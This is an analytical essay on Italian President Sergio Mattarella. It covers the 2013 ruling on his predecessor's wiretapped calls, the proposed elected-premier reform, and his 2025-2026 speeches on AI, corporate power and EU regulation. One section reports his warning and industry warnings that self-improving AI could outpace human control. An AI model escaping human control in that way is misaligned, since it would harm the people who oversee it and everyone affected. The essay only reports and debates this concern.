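Corte costituzionale's *Judgment No. 1 Year 2013* (2013) sets out the case, which came from a criminal investigation in Palermo. Prosecutors suspected that state officials had negotiated with the Mafia between 1992 and 1994, and were tapping the telephone of Nicola Mancino, a former senator. Four of the 9,295 recorded calls were with Napolitano, then President, and lasted 18 minutes in all. The prosecutors considered these four calls irrelevant and planned to have the recordings destroyed through the ordinary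 procedure, in which the lawyers in the case could first listen to them. Napolitano asked the Court to rule that the recordings had to be destroyed at once.

The Constitution has no explicit rule on tapping the President's calls, so the Court started from his role:

1. The President stands outside the three traditional branches of the state. His powers are meant to help the other institutions do their work, without his taking their decisions for them.
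2. To do this he needs constant informal contact with the people who hold those powers. The Court described a "power of persuasion" that he must use discreetly alongside his formal powers.
3. People will not speak freely in such talks if the contents may become public, so persuasion of this kind depends on confidentiality.
4. Since nobody can separate his official and private conversations in advance, the protection covers all of them, including calls that investigators record by chance.

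A judge therefore had to order the recordings destroyed without letting the parties hear them. Some constitutional lawyers objected that the Court had assumed the President's special position and then derived from it an inviolability that is not in the Constitution. The objection has some force, because the Court relied on the constitutional system as a whole where the text did not cover the question. But the ruling only protects the President's conversations. It does not oblige anyone to follow his advice.

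Mattarella sat on the case. The official text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2013) lists him among the judges and names Gaetano Silvestri and Giuseppe Frigo as rapporteurs.

Mattarella has been more public as President than the ruling might suggest. Pinelli argues that the 2018 crisis ended a tradition of reserve, because party leaders were issuing ultimatums online and Mattarella responded by explaining his decisions to the country. Explaining a decision publicly can help defend it, but it also makes it harder for everyone who has taken a position to compromise.

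His persuasion has had mixed results. In April 2017 he urged the Speakers to get the empty seat on the Constitutional Court filled, but Parliament took another 15 months. In August 2019 he signed a security law but wrote to the Speakers and to Conte that its fines of up to €1 million for ships defying a ban on entering Italian waters looked disproportionate. The government cut the maximum to €50,000 in October 2020. By then the League, which had wanted the fines, had left office, so his letter was probably not the main cause. In February 2023 he signed a law extending private beach concessions but warned that the extension conflicted with European Union law. The government extended them again in 2024.

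### The proposal for an elected prime minister

Meloni's government has proposed a constitutional reform, the *premierato*, under which voters would elect the prime minister directly. The Senate passed a version in June 2024. A constitutional amendment needs two votes in each chamber, at least three months apart, and usually a referendum if it falls short of two thirds in either chamber's second vote. The reform was not in force at the end of 2026. On 17 October, the columnist Luca Tentoni concluded in Giornale di Brescia's *Un premierato che resta per ora solo sulla carta* that Meloni had not managed to secure it. A general election is due by the end of 2027, and any bill Parliament has not finished by then lapses.

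The Senate's version would take away most of the President's choice in a crisis. He would have to ask the elected prime minister to form a government. If Parliament passed a motion of no confidence in that prime minister, the President would have to dissolve Parliament. A prime minister who resigned voluntarily could demand a dissolution. Otherwise the President could, only once, either reappoint the same person or appoint a member of Parliament elected on the same side. Under these rules, he could not have chosen Draghi, who was not in Parliament.

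He would still appoint ministers on the prime minister's proposal, so he could legally refuse one, as he refused Savona, but this would be harder to defend against a prime minister whom voters had just elected. The bill would also end his power to appoint senators for life. He could still return laws to parliament and name constitutional judges, and would no longer need a countersignature for either.

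The new electoral law requires each party or coalition to name its candidate for prime minister before the vote. Tentoni argues that this can only be a political promise, because an ordinary law cannot override the President's power under Article 92, and he expects the Constitutional Court to examine the rule. He also notes that the named candidates may matter little if neither side reaches the 42% of the vote required for the majority bonus, because the parties will then probably need a broad coalition under somebody else. If Mattarella serves out his term, he will appoint that prime minister.

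## What he says about AI and how his career shows in it

Mattarella's public statements on AI are moral suasion, and nobody has to act on them. At his yearly meeting with parliamentary reporters on 30 July 2025, he described how he answers political questions in general (Mattarella, 2025, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella*). He said he must not exceed his powers and must respect those of the government and Parliament, but that within those limits he tries to reflect and to encourage others to do the same.

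### From cyberspace to AI

The official text of the speech Mattarella gave on 5 February 2025, when Aix-Marseille University awarded him an honorary doctorate, never mentions artificial intelligence. Some accounts nevertheless date his warnings about AI to that day. La Voce di New York (2025) reported four days later that he had spoken there about AI, jobs and the taxes that technology companies avoid. The article seems to have mixed in remarks from other occasions. It quotes him as saying that the technological revolution must stay human, which is close to his end-of-year message for 2023, as Blitz Quotidiano reported it at the time.

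The Marseille speech, *L'ordine internazionale tra regole, cooperazione, competizione e nuovi espansionismi* (Mattarella, 2025), was about the international order and the danger of repeating the 1930s. In one short passage, Mattarella attacked "neo-feudal lords of the third millennium" who want to run parts of cyberspace and outer space, calling them "almost usurpers of democratic sovereignty". He then quoted Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states from claiming territory in space. That article does not mention companies, but another makes states responsible for what their companies do there.

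Three months later he spoke in Coimbra at the yearly meeting of Cotec, a group of foundations that promote innovation in Italy, Spain and Portugal. In *Statement by President Mattarella at the 18th COTEC Europe Summit*, he mentioned AI once, listing generative AI with quantum computers and biotechnology as industries that need investment on a European scale. He worried that Europe would fall behind. In September 2025 he returned to the subject of private power in a video message to a business forum in Cernobbio. According to Particle.news' *Mattarella Calls on EU to Reassert International Law, Check Corporate Power*, he compared multinationals to the East India Companies, chartered trading companies that once ruled territory and kept armies.

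In 2026 AI became a subject in its own right:

| Date | Occasion | What he added |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Cotec symposium, Venice | A whole speech on AI, work and private power |
| 14 September | Birthday message to Pope Leo XIV | New technologies may threaten the central place of human beings |
| 15 September | World Jurist Association, Quirinale | States must recover their authority over private companies |
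| 26 October | Festival of Regions, Florence | Developers may lose control, and the race needs a brake |
| 26 November | Pontifical Lateran University, Rome | People may stop developing their own intelligence |
| 3 December | Nobel Peace laureates, Quirinale | AI in war, and common international rules |

He therefore expressed concern about private power in both years. In 2026 he also began to make claims about the technology itself and what it does to people who rely on it.

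### Using AI and governing it

Mattarella does not oppose AI. In his Venice speech, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella, al XIX Simposio COTEC*, he called it a "fascinating instrument" that could raise productivity, improve public services and free up people's time. In Florence, according to the text in Italian Network's *Italiani.Italiani all'estero* (2026), he said it would be "an error" to fear or reject tools that already increase collective wellbeing.

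Mattarella begins his case for governing AI by comparing it with earlier machines. He said in Venice that those mostly took over manual and repetitive work, while AI takes on writing, analysis, design, advice and decision support. He therefore expects AI to affect behaviour and social order more than earlier inventions did, and to widen inequality because it most helps those who already have capital, energy, data and advanced skills. He added that 99% of the world's people are passive users of new technologies. He gave no source for the figure, and something similar is true of most machines people use.

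At the Lateran University, the Pope's university in Rome, Mattarella applied the argument to individuals. He warned that people risk retreating and no longer using their own intelligence, even though those who govern the new tools need more "preparation and intellectual strength". He credited this warning to the Pope, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mattarella*, a news agency report of his short greeting.

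Mattarella's thinking about work owes more to Pope Leo XIV than to law. In Venice he quoted the passage on work from the Pope's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, and he cited the encyclical again on 3 December. Mattarella comes from the Catholic left of Christian Democracy, so he may well have agreed with the Pope about work long before AI became a political subject, though this is a guess because he does not mention his party past in these speeches.

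### Private companies and the authority of states

The argument he repeats most often is about the power of a handful of companies. In Venice he said that "very few private" owners control the new technologies and are entering fields that belonged to states and treaty organisations, "starting with space". He argued that these companies have become powerful enough to claim the right to ignore or even overturn the rules, and called this an obvious question of sovereignty.

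Three months later he told the World Jurist Association, an international body of lawyers, that states and international organisations must restore their "lost authority" over such companies. He described the companies as acting "outside every rule", according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. On 3 December he said that they now influence the balance of power between countries.

He named no company and did not distinguish AI developers from satellite operators or social networks, although they raise different problems. A company that provides military communications by satellite does a job that states used to do themselves, while one that trains a language model is mostly doing something new. "Outside every rule" is also too strong, because data protection and competition law already apply to these companies in the European Union. In Florence he praised the EU's AI rules as among the most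 advanced anywhere.

His legal training is most visible in a maxim he quoted in Venice. He said that an Italian jurist, whom he did not name, wrote eight hundred years ago *Quilibet in domo sua dicitur rex*, everyone counts as king in his own house. He presented it as a principle that broke the absolute power of the states of the time, so it began as a protection against government. He then used it against companies, saying they are kings in their own house but not in other people's houses or in "common areas".

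The maxim limits private freedom without being hostile to private business. But it doesn't define what counts as a company's own house. Much of the debate is about whether a model that a company trains on text from the public web is the company's own property or something built on a shared resource.

Other constitutional lawyers share the worry. On 9 June 2026, eight days before Venice, Antonini, the vice-president of the Constitutional Court, addressed Mattarella and others at a seminar in Rome. In his talk, *Stato di diritto e intelligenza artificiale* (Antonini, 2026), he explained that the rule of law had until recently been meant essentially to stop governments abusing public power. He saw a break with that tradition in a document by the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law. If Mattarella's colleagues are asking the same question, his career explains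 less of his interest in it.

He makes the same complaint about countries. When the University of Florence gave him an honorary degree on 10 March 2026, he warned of a demand to act "outside the rules of states and supranational bodies" (LaPresse, 2026). He sees technology companies as one part of a wider retreat from the order built after 1945.

In 1990 he resigned as a minister over a broadcasting law that suited Berlusconi's channels. None of these speeches mentions the resignation, so any link between it and his statements on AI is an inference. Both cases involve companies with great influence over what people see and hear. In 1990, though, the government was writing a law that a company wanted, while the companies he describes in 2026 disregard the law.

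His 1983 essay on Parliament may be a better comparison. In it he defended interest groups that bring their demands to lawmakers, but that defence would not cover companies that act without asking any parliament. Mattarella has not made this comparison in the speeches either.

### Rights and responsibility

Mattarella told the World Jurist Association that innovation must stay "anchored" to respect for dignity, freedom and fundamental rights. He also said there that inviolable rights and the basic principles of the legal system cannot depend on "the contingencies of political decision". il Giornale's *Il monito di Mattarella sull’AI* (2026) reports the second statement as a separate point about politics and law, and the link to his remarks on AI is the newspaper's own.

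The wording closely resembles that of the Constitutional Court, which holds that some principles and rights limit even constitutional amendments and international law. In October 2014, while Mattarella was a judge there, the Court relied on this doctrine when it refused to apply a rule of international law that protected Germany from claims by victims of Nazi crimes. Under the same doctrine, no majority in Parliament could authorise a use of AI that violates such rights, though judges would still have to decide which uses do.

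His other legal theme is accountability. In Venice he asked what values guide the computers behind AI, and what goals people have programmed them to pursue. He then said that in a free society the rule for everyone is "responsibility", which he explained as having to account for one's actions. On 3 December he applied this to people who use AI. According to another agency report, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mattarella*, he said that people face a temptation to delegate decisions to machines and must recover the courage to take responsibility for their choices.

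Mattarella fears that nobody will answer for decisions left to machines. That concern would be familiar to a teacher of parliamentary law, and to a President whose acts need a countersignature so that somebody answers for each of them. The link between this rule and his view of AI is again an inference.

According to a third report, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mattarella*, he said on the same day that the question becomes more delicate when armies use AI in crises and armed conflicts. He was once minister of defence, but the reported remarks do not draw on that experience or propose a rule for weapons.

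### Loss of control and the race

Mattarella made his strongest claim about AI on 26 October in Florence. He said that developing models through machine learning could lead to "a loss of control" over technological processes. He called for a brake on the increasingly extreme competition between a few companies, whose results science cannot currently predict.

In machine learning, developers run a program that uses large amounts of data to adjust a system until it performs well, rather than writing the system's rules themselves. They can test the result, but they cannot tell from the code how it will behave. Mattarella did not explain how this might lead to a loss of control.

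Instead he said the technology companies themselves sometimes recognise the risk. He named no company, but he probably had in mind the previous month's warnings. Sky TG24's *Dibattito AI, Mattarella* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had asked for slower development. Amodei said that AI could now improve itself, and that this process, if left unchecked, might advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. His competitors Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the call.

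Mattarella trained in law, so he is passing on a technical judgement that he cannot check himself. The companies know their systems better than almost anyone, and their warnings about their own products deserve some weight. Sceptics reply that such warnings also advertise how powerful the products are, and that rules written in response may suit companies that are already large.

His argument for a brake holds even if the companies are wrong that control will fail, as long as there is a serious possibility of failure that nobody can rule out and the harm would be hard to undo. Whether a brake would work is a harder question, because if one company or country slows down, the others may continue without it. Mattarella recognised part of this problem on 3 December, when he called AI a new field of competition between states and asked for common rules. He did not say what should happen if a major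 power refused to join.

### What he asks of Europe

In Venice he said that the European Union must move from stating principles to "concrete decisions". He said that strategies had been discussed enough, and that governments should drop their "timidity and reservations" and stop holding back common action. Italy's government is one of them, so this was fairly direct criticism by the standards of his office.

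He was less direct about what to decide. He asked for stronger support for innovation, new skills for millions of workers, and wider public understanding of how AI works. In Coimbra he had asked for joint European investment. In Florence he wanted governments to slow the race and to adopt and apply suitable regulation.

He left others to decide who would apply the brake, what it would measure, when it would take effect and what the penalties would be. He did not propose a licence for powerful models or a new authority. This fits the limits he described to the reporters in 2025, since political direction, the subject of his 1964 thesis, belongs to Parliament and the government. His proposals are also easy to agree with because they leave open the choices that would divide people.

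His praise for Europe's rules puts him on one side of a dispute. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and places stricter requirements on riskier systems. In September 2025 Draghi, whose report on European competitiveness Mattarella had praised in Coimbra, called for a pause in the upcoming rules for high-risk systems. Two months later the European Commission proposed to delay them.

Mattarella said in Florence that Europe leads in this field, "as it would be wise to recognise". This seems to be a reply to critics of the rules, though he named nobody. He defended the rules by saying they can guide development and, where necessary, block uses that conflict with fundamental rights. He didn't answer the objection that they also discourage the investment he had asked for in Coimbra.

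### Law 132 of 2025

A president's signature adds little to a law, as Italy's AI law shows. The government wrote the bill, which Meloni and her justice minister, Carlo Nordio, proposed and the cabinet approved in April 2024. Mattarella gave the usual authorisation to present it to Parliament. The two chambers amended it and finished voting on 17 September 2025. Mattarella signed it six days later, and it came into force on 10 October.

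*Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) records this division of work in its opening formula: the Chamber and the Senate have approved the law, and the President promulgates it. Article 1 promotes "correct, transparent and responsible" use of AI with human beings at the centre, and provides for oversight of economic and social risks and effects on fundamental rights.

Under later articles, judges keep all decisions about the meaning of the law and the assessment of evidence, and doctors keep the final decision about treatment. The law makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or voices of them without their consent. The law leaves much of the detail to later government decrees.

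The emphasis on human beings sounds like Mattarella, but it is common in European documents on AI, so it is not evidence that he shaped the text.

The law also expressly adds no duties for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the EU regulation, so it contains nothing that would slow the race between developers. He asked for that slowdown 13 months after signing the law. He could not have added such a measure by returning the bill to Parliament.

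### Reactions

Nobody has publicly traced a law, an EU decision or a company's commitment to any of these speeches. The closest thing to a result came from the summit of Nobel Peace laureates in Rome. Mattarella received its delegation on 3 December 2026, and the next day the participants asked for a binding international treaty on AI and a ban on autonomous weapons, according to Zazoom's *Summit Nobel per la Pace appello finale* (2026), which summarises a Vatican News report. Both demands go further than his reported call for common rules. There is no sign that his speech prompted them, and disarmament campaigners had been making such demands for years.

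Criticism has been scarce too. The alternative news site Byoblu's article *Mattarella sull’IA ai Nobel per la Pace al Quirinale* (2026) objected that the technology giants may write the common rules he wants. Mattarella is not known to have replied. His September speech contains part of an answer, since he wants states to regain authority over these companies, not share it with them. But governments need technical knowledge to write rules for AI, and the companies hold much of it. Mattarella himself relied on the companies in Florence for his warning about loss of control.
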